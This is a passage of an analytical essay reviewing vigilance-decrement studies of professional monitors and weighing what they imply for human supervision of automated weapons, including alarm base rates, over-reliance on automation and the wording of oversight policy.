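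The result also suggests that professionals doing a familiar task in a laboratory don't necessarily show a decline. But the evidence is mixed. Buser and colleagues cite a 2007 laboratory study by Ghylin and others in which professional screeners worked for four hours. After the first hour, the screeners detected fewer threats, but they also raised fewer false alarms and worked faster, which again suggests growing caution.

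How often threats appear can matter much more than the small declines measured at airports. Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats* describes experiments that simulated video surveillance with volunteers. They missed about 45 percent of threats when only two appeared in two hours, compared with 25 percent when threats were more frequent.

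### Controllers and students on the same watch

None of the military experiments had professionals and students do the same monitoring task, but the FAA made that comparison with air traffic controllers. In *Performance of Air Traffic Control Specialists (ATCS's) on a Laboratory Radar Monitoring* (1982), Thackray and Touchstone had 16 instructors from the FAA's academy, who averaged more than ten years' field experience, watch a simulated radar screen for two hours. As in the FAA's 1979 experiment, they had to spot altitudes outside set limits among 16 aircraft. Thackray and Touchstone compared them with 16 students from one of their earlier experiments with untrained volunteers.

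The controllers noticed signals faster than the students throughout and missed only 2 of 640. Half of the students missed at least one signal, and five missed between two and four. But both groups slowed by similar amounts in the last half-hour. Experience therefore seems to have improved overall performance without preventing the decline over time.

With 16 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the two declines. The controllers were also older than the students and found the task more monotonous, probably because it left out most of what makes their usual work interesting. Thackray and Touchstone didn't consider the slowing itself very large, but worried more about what it implied for a controller who suddenly had to handle an emergency after 90 quiet minutes.

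Half of the controllers did a version of the task that closely resembled supervising a machine. After reporting that an altitude was wrong, they had to wait for the computer to correct it and step in only if it failed, which it never did. These controllers took longer on average to notice the signals than those who made every correction themselves, but with eight people in each group, the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether relying on the computer made them complacent.

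### Specialist camera operators

Camera operators judge people's behaviour instead of reading numbers. In *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance* (Donald, Donald and Thatcher, 2015), 42 full-time operators watched a 90-minute video for four kinds of behaviour. The group's detection rate did not decline. These appear to be the same operators whose loss of concentration See cites in support of the laboratory findings. If so, many of them lost concentration at times without the group's detection rate falling.

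The researchers then added 31 novices and divided the operators by the kind of surveillance they did at work. *Optimal Characteristics of Inserted Graphic Objects in Stimulating CCTV Operator Vigilance* (Donald, 2011), the thesis behind the article, describes 29 surveillance specialists and 13 general control-room staff. Detection declined among the novices and the general staff, but the specialists' detection held steady for an hour and then improved.

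Everyone watched the same video, so easier targets in the last half-hour can't explain why the specialists improved while the others got worse. Something about the specialists must account for it, such as their experience, their training, how their employers selected them or their interest in the task. The difference needs confirming, because the researchers divided the operators only after the first stage of the study and just 13 operators were general staff.

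This is the best evidence that the right kind of experience can prevent a decline, but it supports a narrower claim than the one critics usually make about trained operators. The general staff also monitored cameras as their job, and their detection still fell. A soldier with experience of many other kinds of watch might resemble the general staff more than the specialists.

Performance was steady but not good. The 73 people detected only half of the target behaviours, although all were visible, and they often raised false alarms.

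The video was also much busier than the real job. Marois, Lafond and Tremblay (2026), in *Gaze-aware support for security surveillance*, cite a report that an operator in a local police station might see one critical incident every four days. At the Quebec City airport, where they tested a device that warns operators about neglected cameras, staff also answered calls and wrote reports. These duties break up the monotony but take people's eyes off the screens. Donald points out that real offenders often disguise what they are doing.

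### Tests before and after a shift

Other studies of professionals measured alertness with a separate test. The 30 ships' officers in the bridge-simulator experiment took a five-minute reaction test at the start and end of each four-hour watch. Their average reaction time rose from 281 to 289 milliseconds. The average rose to 306 milliseconds when the researchers made them work through a rest period, so that they were on duty for 16 hours and missed a chance to sleep.

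An eight-millisecond delay makes no difference to someone watching for ships. More seriously, a third of the officers fell asleep during at least one watch in which researchers recorded their brain activity. Average reaction time on a short test does little to predict whether someone will fall asleep on watch, because taking the test can itself wake people up.

*A Simulation Study of the Effects of Sleep Deprivation, Time of Watch* (D'Amico, Kaufman and Saxe, 1986) tested 25 experienced second mates on a simulated four-hour open-sea watch, after either a night's sleep or none. Three ships and one instrument failure appeared during the watch. Officers who had not slept took longer to detect the ships. The officers felt that their performance worsened as the watch went on, yet they generally checked the radar more often. Three ships are too few to show whether detection declined, but the radar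 checks suggest that officers who can choose where to look may make an effort to compensate.

*Assessing Signal Detection Performance Under Operational Fatigue in Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) reports a similar mix of slowing and compensation. Seventeen licensed controllers took a three-minute test before their shift, during a break and after the shift. They became slower and had more lapses, especially on night shifts, but rarely failed to respond to a signal. Some were already impaired before starting work, judging by comparison with 36 young adults who had been awake for 20 hours.

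Like military watchkeepers, ships' officers and controllers have long shifts, night work and quiet periods. But their reaction tests have the same limits as the Predator crews' test, so the results are better evidence of fatigue than of a vigilance decrement.

### Which conditions go with a small decline

The studies that measured detection differed in several conditions at once.

| People and task | Time to respond | Breaks | Who sets the pace | Adversary in the real job | Change over time |
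|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast-screening readers | No fixed limit | When they choose | The reader | No | No clear loss of detection, fewer false recalls |
| Baggage screeners, ordinary workload | About 20 s | Usually every 20 min | Partly the queue | Yes | Little or no loss |
| Baggage screeners, high workload | About 20 s | Usually every 20 min | Partly the queue | Yes | Up to 7 points lost in 30 min |
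| Controllers in the FAA simulation | 60 s | None in 2 hours | The computer | No | Slower after 90 min, hardly any misses |
| Specialist camera operators | While the behaviour is visible | None in 90 min | The video | Yes | Steady, then better |
| General camera staff | While the behaviour is visible | None in 90 min | The video | Yes | Detection fell |

The decline was most consistently small or absent when the workload was moderate and the signal stayed in view long enough for people to recover from a lapse. Control over pace and breaks probably helps too, but the evidence is less direct. Breast-screening readers had that control, but they also had still images and a strong reason to care, and no study of them varied these conditions separately. The camera specialists did well without control over the pace.

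Real consequences seem neither necessary nor sufficient for sustaining detection. The specialists' detection held up although nothing depended on the video, whereas detection by baggage screeners responsible for real flights fell by several points when they were busy. Professional experience wasn't always enough either, as the controllers and the general camera staff showed.

Baggage screening under pressure is the closest of these jobs to military monitoring, because the screener has an adversary, a deadline and limited control over the pace. Professionals doing real work also showed the clearest decline in this job. But targets were far more common than on most military watches. The screeners in Buser and colleagues' field study saw a projected threat about every six minutes, and the system told them immediately whenever they missed one.

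## What the evidence can support about weapon supervision

Unlike a baggage screener, who has to judge every bag, a person on the loop can finish a whole shift without making a judgement, because the weapon selects and attacks targets unless somebody objects. The supervisor's job is to prevent the rare attack that should not happen, which requires noticing that something is wrong, correctly judging that the weapon has made a mistake, and stopping it before it fires.

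The Pentagon calls such weapons "operator-supervised", though the category is blurred in practice. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites the Altius, a drone that the American company Anduril has marketed as having an "operator on the loop". Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that a person must still make the final decision on each target, which puts the operator *in* the loop.

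The same drone could be set up to wait for an operator's approval before attacking, or to attack unless the operator objects. A lapse of attention delays the attack under the first arrangement but lets a mistaken attack happen under the second. Vigilance research therefore matters most to the second arrangement. An operator who has to approve each attack is more likely to fail by accepting a bad recommendation while alert.

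### The supervisor's job beside the laboratory watch

| Feature | Typical laboratory watch | Supervising an automated weapon | Probable effect of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals | 6 to 60 an hour | Possibly none for months | More misses from the start |
| Other events | Frequent and evenly spaced | Irregular, with long lulls and sudden rushes | Harder to time a rest safely |
| Conspicuousness | Faint but visible | Anything from a warning light to a mismatch between two records | Depends on the console |
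| How long the signal lasts | Often a second or less | Until the weapon fires | Fewer misses after short lapses |
| Decision | Press a key | Decide whether to overrule the machine | A further way to fail |
| Deadline | Lateness has no consequences | A late stop is useless | Slowing matters more |
| Alerts | None | Sometimes | Easier to notice errors, if people trust the alerts |
| Length of watch | Half an hour to two hours | A full shift, often at night | More fatigue |

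The standard laboratory task may be easier than the real one in one respect. Its events arrive at fixed intervals, so volunteers can look away between them without risk, whereas aircraft don't arrive on a schedule. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments by Scerbo and colleagues that removed this opportunity by making the intervals irregular, and performance got worse. Critics of the laboratory tend to focus instead on differences that favour the operator, such as the longer-lasting signal.

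The same chapter summarizes what the laboratory has learned as a function of five things:

*P* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *U*, *B*, *C*)

A watcher's performance depends on which sense the signal reaches, how much the signal stands out, how uncertain the watcher is about when and where it will appear, the background of harmless events and the complexity of the task. For most of these factors, researchers know only whether a change improves or worsens performance, so nobody can calculate a detection rate from a console's specifications.

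It is unclear how task complexity affects the vigilance decrement. Adams's volunteers watched up to 36 symbols with little or no decline in performance, but Jerison found in 1963 that people monitoring three displays at once declined from the first signal onwards. A weapon supervisor with several screens could resemble either group.

Designers can control some of the factors that affect detection. When Corcoran and colleagues abruptly made the sounds in a listening task louder halfway through a session, people detected more signals for the rest of it. People also do better when they can both see and hear a signal than when they can only see or only hear it. A console could therefore pair a symbol with a tone, or make its warnings stronger late in a shift.

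Training could plausibly help operators avoid the vigilance decrement. In an experiment by Fisk and Schneider, people practised detecting certain signals over several hundred trials, until recognizing them took almost no effort. Their performance then stayed stable throughout the watch, and the decrement appeared only in tasks that still needed deliberate attention. But this training requires plenty of practice on signals that look much the same each time. A weapon's mistakes may have little in common with one another, and a supervisor on real duty might not see several hundred of them in an entire career, so the practice would have to come from a simulator.

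### What people mean by vigilance in the weapons debate

Several of the best-known arguments that people can't reliably supervise automated weapons don't rest on the vigilance decrement, though such arguments often sound as if they do.

John Hawley, a psychologist who studied Patriot crews for the US Army after the 2003 shootdowns, concluded that crews had trusted the automation too readily and had too little training for when it was wrong. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons in 2012, stresses how much damage a malfunctioning weapon can do before anyone corrects it. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, argues that people who must decide quickly tend to accept what a machine proposes without looking for contrary evidence.

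All of these arguments would apply to a supervisor who had just sat down, so showing that experienced operators don't decline during a watch would not weaken them. They do have weaknesses. Hawley's evidence comes from people supervising weapons, but a few accidents can't show how often crews caught the system's mistakes, because a mistake that somebody stops in time attracts much less investigation.

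Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, has done work closer to vigilance research. She helped run the four-hour simulation in which people often looked away from the mission, but the simulation had too few targets to show whether detection declined.

Much of the public argument in 2026 was about speed. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reported on a September hearing in Washington where critics raised this concern. If they are right, even a perfectly attentive person could not keep up, so measurements of attention cannot test their claim.

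Human-factors reviews appeal most directly to laboratory research. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter written for tank crews, calls monitoring for infrequent signals a task "for which humans are not well suited" and warns that the problem returns whenever an automated system malfunctions. The chapter has good evidence that people miss rare signals. In several experiments it describes, people missed signals without getting worse over time, so its warning would hold even for jobs that produce no vigilance decrement.

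See asks a more practical question, whether a sentry is the best choice for a given post or needs an automated aid. Her answer still gives people a role, because radar has trouble detecting swimmers, low-flying aircraft and life rafts, among other things, and sometimes shows objects that aren't there. This supports using human judgement to identify contacts, but it doesn't imply that the same person can watch an empty sea for six hours without missing anything.

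### What official policies require

The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires designs that allow commanders and operators to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever force is used. The clause sets no minimum for how many mistakes a supervisor must catch. The Congressional Research Service (2026) quotes an earlier government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, and according to Just Security the word has no agreed definition. American officials have defended the vagueness by saying that the right level of judgment varies with the circumstances. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the directive for keeping this wording from the 2012 version instead of clarifying it.

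The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline passed around September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. The memorandum also requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". A supervisor with a screen and a working stop button arguably has that ability, even if they would usually notice the problem too late.

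A bill in Congress might require more than the directive does. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee's draft, finished in June 2026, would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive requires only that the design *allow* them to, and a console can allow judgement that nobody exercises. Taken literally, the draft's wording would make the supervisor's actual behaviour part of the requirement.

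Other governments use similar language. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, cites "appropriate human oversight" as the British standard and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" as NATO's. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants firmer limits. Its *Autonomous weapons* (2026), published on 18 November, urged states to preserve "meaningful human control". Six days later, the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (*ICRC president*, 2026).

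None of these phrases depends on laboratory findings about vigilance, since they could rest entirely on the view that a person ought to be responsible for killing. But if "meaningful" or "appropriate" control includes a realistic chance of stopping a mistake, how well supervisors detect mistakes is relevant to whether a weapon complies.

Such evidence would fit within existing US policy. According to the Department of Defense's summary of the 2023 directive, a weapon system must have demonstrated its performance "under realistic conditions". If the supervisor counts as part of the system, a realistic test would let the weapon perform correctly for hours, or preferably for many shifts, before it made a mistake. A test in which the supervisor knows that a mistake is coming within ten minutes measures performance on a much easier task.

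### Three chances to fail

A simple model shows how much the vigilance decrement could matter compared with other problems. The chance that a supervisor stops a mistaken attack is

chance of noticing × chance of judging rightly × chance of acting in time

Each term counts only the mistakes for which the previous step succeeded. A 0.6 for judgement, for example, means that of the mistakes the supervisor notices, they recognize 60 percent as mistakes. All the numbers in the table are invented.

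| Case | Notices | Judges rightly | Acts in time | Stops the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.85 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.46 |
| Laboratory-sized drop in noticing | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.41 |
| Shorter deadline | 0.85 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Perfect noticing | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Better judgement | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.61 |

In the baseline case, the supervisor would fail to stop 541 out of 1,000 mistaken attacks. A drop in vigilance as large as the one found in laboratories would add 54 failures, and the shorter deadline would add 255. Even a supervisor who noticed everything would fail to stop 460, so on these numbers a commander would gain more from improving the supervisor's judgement than from eliminating inattention.

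Different numbers would give a different ranking, but a ten-point drop in noticing can never lower the final figure by more than ten points. The drop is multiplied by the other two terms, which are never more than 1. The vigilance decrement therefore matters most where supervision is otherwise good, because those terms are then closest to 1.

That limit applies only if the decrement consists of extra misses. If supervisors also notice mistakes later, they have less time to act, so the decrement lowers their chance of acting in time too. Suppose that late in the watch the chance of noticing a mistake falls to 0.75, and slower detection cuts the chance of acting in time from 0.9 to 0.7. The supervisor then stops 32% of mistaken attacks, a loss of 14 percentage points. The FAA's students took nine seconds longer to find matching altitudes by the end of their watch, which suggests that slower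 detection could matter more than extra misses when time is short.

The last term also depends on whether the supervisor can still communicate with the weapon. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian airfields with drones that, according to Just Security, could adjust their flight and identify targets after losing radio contact with their pilots. A supervisor who notices a mistake after contact is lost cannot correct it. If a fifth of mistaken attacks happened out of contact, the 0.9 would become 0.72 and the final figure would drop from 0.46 to 0.37. This loss is larger than the one caused by a laboratory-sized drop in noticing, and coffee or rest would not reduce it.

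### Why most warnings are false

If people are bad at noticing rare mistakes, a second program could check the weapon's classifications and sound an alarm when one looks doubtful. The supervisor would then only have to respond to a conspicuous signal instead of searching the display. That should reduce the vigilance decrement, since the students the FAA tested never missed the Xs on their screens. But when mistakes are rare, most alarms are false.

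Let *P* be the share of classifications that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong ones that set off the alarm, and *f* the share of correct ones that set it off. Then

share of alarms that are true = *P* × *h* / [*P* × *h* + (1 − *P*) × *f*]

The fraction is true alarms divided by all alarms. The table assumes an excellent alarm, which flags 99 percent of wrong classifications and 1 percent of correct ones.

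| Wrong classifications | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

The alarm is equally accurate in every row, but its warnings become less trustworthy as the weapon makes fewer mistakes. For 90 percent of alarms to be true when one classification in 1,000 is wrong, the alarm could go off for only about one correct classification in 9,000. Engineers can usually get closer to that by making the alarm stricter, but it then misses more of the weapon's mistakes.

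In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) had participants do a tracking task and react to warnings that interrupted it. The researchers varied the share of warnings that were true, and used bonuses and penalties to encourage both good tracking and quick reactions. Participants responded quickly when most warnings were true and mostly slowly when few were. At intermediate shares, their response times formed two separate clusters, one fast and one slow.

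Getty and colleagues found that people's strategies were close to the best possible for the payments on offer, since leaving the tracking task to respond to a warning that was probably false cost them money. Their slow responses came from this strategy, not from a failure of attention, and a fresh, motivated and well-trained person would do the same.

The critics' point about stakes has some merit here. Delay made sense given the experiment's payments, but it could be a mistake when lives are at stake. Suppose a weapon system classifies 2,000 aircraft a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong. The excellent alarm would go off about 22 times a day, and two of those alarms would be true. A supervisor with little else to do could easily check all 22, and the regular interruptions might even help them stay alert. Checking every alarm would be much harder during a missile raid, when checking a false alarm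 takes time from a real threat and pausing the weapon could get people killed.

An alarm can also make supervisors less careful about mistakes that it doesn't flag. If the alarm program uses the same radar data as the weapon, a misleading return could cause errors in both, and the supervisor would see a high-confidence classification with no warning.

### Trusting a machine that is nearly always right

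The same arithmetic applies to the supervisor's own doubts. Suppose the weapon gets one classification in 1,000 wrong, and a supervisor who examines a classification carefully judges it correctly 95 percent of the time. When this supervisor concludes that the weapon has made a mistake, the formula gives only a 2 percent chance that the supervisor is right.

A supervisor who wanted to be right as often as possible would therefore never overrule the weapon, and so would stop no mistaken attacks. Intervening makes sense only if letting a mistaken attack happen is at least 53 times as bad as halting a justified one. That is probably true for an airliner in peacetime, but it is less obvious for an aircraft that may be about to bomb the supervisor's own base. Relying on the weapon can thus be reasonable in each case and still defeat the purpose of supervision. Units that want supervisors to intervene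 on a 2 percent suspicion need to tell them so, and must not punish them for the 49 wrong interventions that come with each right one.

People can also rely on automation by not checking it in the first place. Molloy and Parasuraman had volunteers monitor an automated system that failed just once in half an hour. Those who had other tasks were more likely to miss the failure than those who only watched. Volunteers also missed it more often when it came late in the session, so time on task mattered, but many of those with other tasks missed it even when it came early. The students in the Florida drone simulation likewise trusted the strike software too much at first.

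More recent work suggests that reliance depends on what people know about AI. In a 2024 study by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and some participants received advice from an AI. People with very little experience of AI tended to distrust the advice. Those who knew slightly more tended to rely on it too much, and that tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public answering a survey with no lives at stake, so the result is weak evidence about air-defence crews, but it fits Hawley's view that brief familiarization with an automated system isn't enough.

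Relieving the supervisor every 20 minutes might prevent most of a vigilance decrement, but it would not address over-reliance or the effects of false alarms, because the replacement would have the same trust in the machine and the same experience of false alarms.

### How far the argument can go

People sometimes conclude from the laboratory findings that human supervision of weapons is an illusion. That argument depends on a series of claims, and the evidence is weaker for the later ones.

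The claim that people decline on long watches is well supported for laboratory tasks and moderately well supported for work that resembles them. The best evidence against it is that many trained people have not declined. The specialist camera operators improved, breast-screening readers showed no clear loss of detection, and soldiers on simulated sentry duty hit as many targets at the end as at the beginning. These results are good evidence that decline isn't inevitable. But the same soldiers got slower, so the claim still holds if it includes slowing and allows for exceptions.

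The claim that "they decline by a known amount" is poorly supported. Teichner's ten points are an average across laboratory studies that varied widely, and the NORAD operators declined less than laboratory volunteers usually do. Engineers have to assume some figure, and ten points is more prudent than zero, so using it is reasonable as long as they also try other values. In the model above, the chance of stopping a mistaken attack falls from 0.46 to 0.41 if noticing drops by ten points, and to 0.35 if it drops by 20. If a weapon is acceptable at 0.41 but not at 0.35, the decision to accept it depends too heavily on the assumed drop.

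The claim that "a supervisor will miss the rare error" holds for a weapon that makes many errors, but it is too strong for any single error. Even a supervisor who stops 90 percent of mistaken attacks will more likely than not let through at least one of the first seven, because 0.9⁷ is about 0.48. Over the life of a weapon that makes many mistakes, the supervisor is almost certain to miss at least one. The best evidence against the claim for a single error comes from the FAA students who watched for the number 999 and missed hardly any signals, although those signals were frequent and required no judgment.

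The claim doesn't depend on the vigilance decrement either, because rare errors, trust in the machine and short deadlines can all cause failures from the first minute.

Human supervision can still be valuable when supervisors miss most mistaken attacks. Stopping 46 percent of them would matter a great deal to the people under attack. Supervisors and commanders can also decide before a watch begins where the weapon may operate, for how long and against what kind of target. A limit that keeps an air-defence battery from firing into a civilian air corridor works just as well when the operators are inattentive.

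The strongest argument on the other side is that weak supervision can do harm by making a weapon seem safer than it is. Suppose a military would deploy a weapon without a supervisor only if it made no more than 2 mistaken attacks in 10,000, but accepts 5 in 10,000 if a person supervises it. If the supervisor stops 46 percent of those attacks, about 2.7 remain, so the supervised weapon would kill more people by mistake than the unsupervised one. Supervision is therefore dangerous when planners overestimate it, and the remedy is to measure how well it works before relaxing any other safeguard.

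Critics of the laboratory research could make the same overestimate. They are right that nobody has shown a large decline in vigilance among motivated operators supervising real weapons, but researchers have hardly looked. The lack of evidence for a decline also doesn't show how many errors supervisors miss at their best. A military that relies on supervisors to catch errors should have to provide evidence that they catch them.

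Planted errors would make that possible. If supervisors stop all *n* of the errors that a unit plants, the highest miss rate *m* still compatible with the result, at the usual 95 percent confidence, satisfies

(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05

With 30 planted errors and no failures, *m* is still almost 10 percent. Getting it below 1 percent takes about 300 planted errors in a row without a failure. A post staffed around the clock, with one planted error in each four-hour watch, would need 50 days to reach that number.
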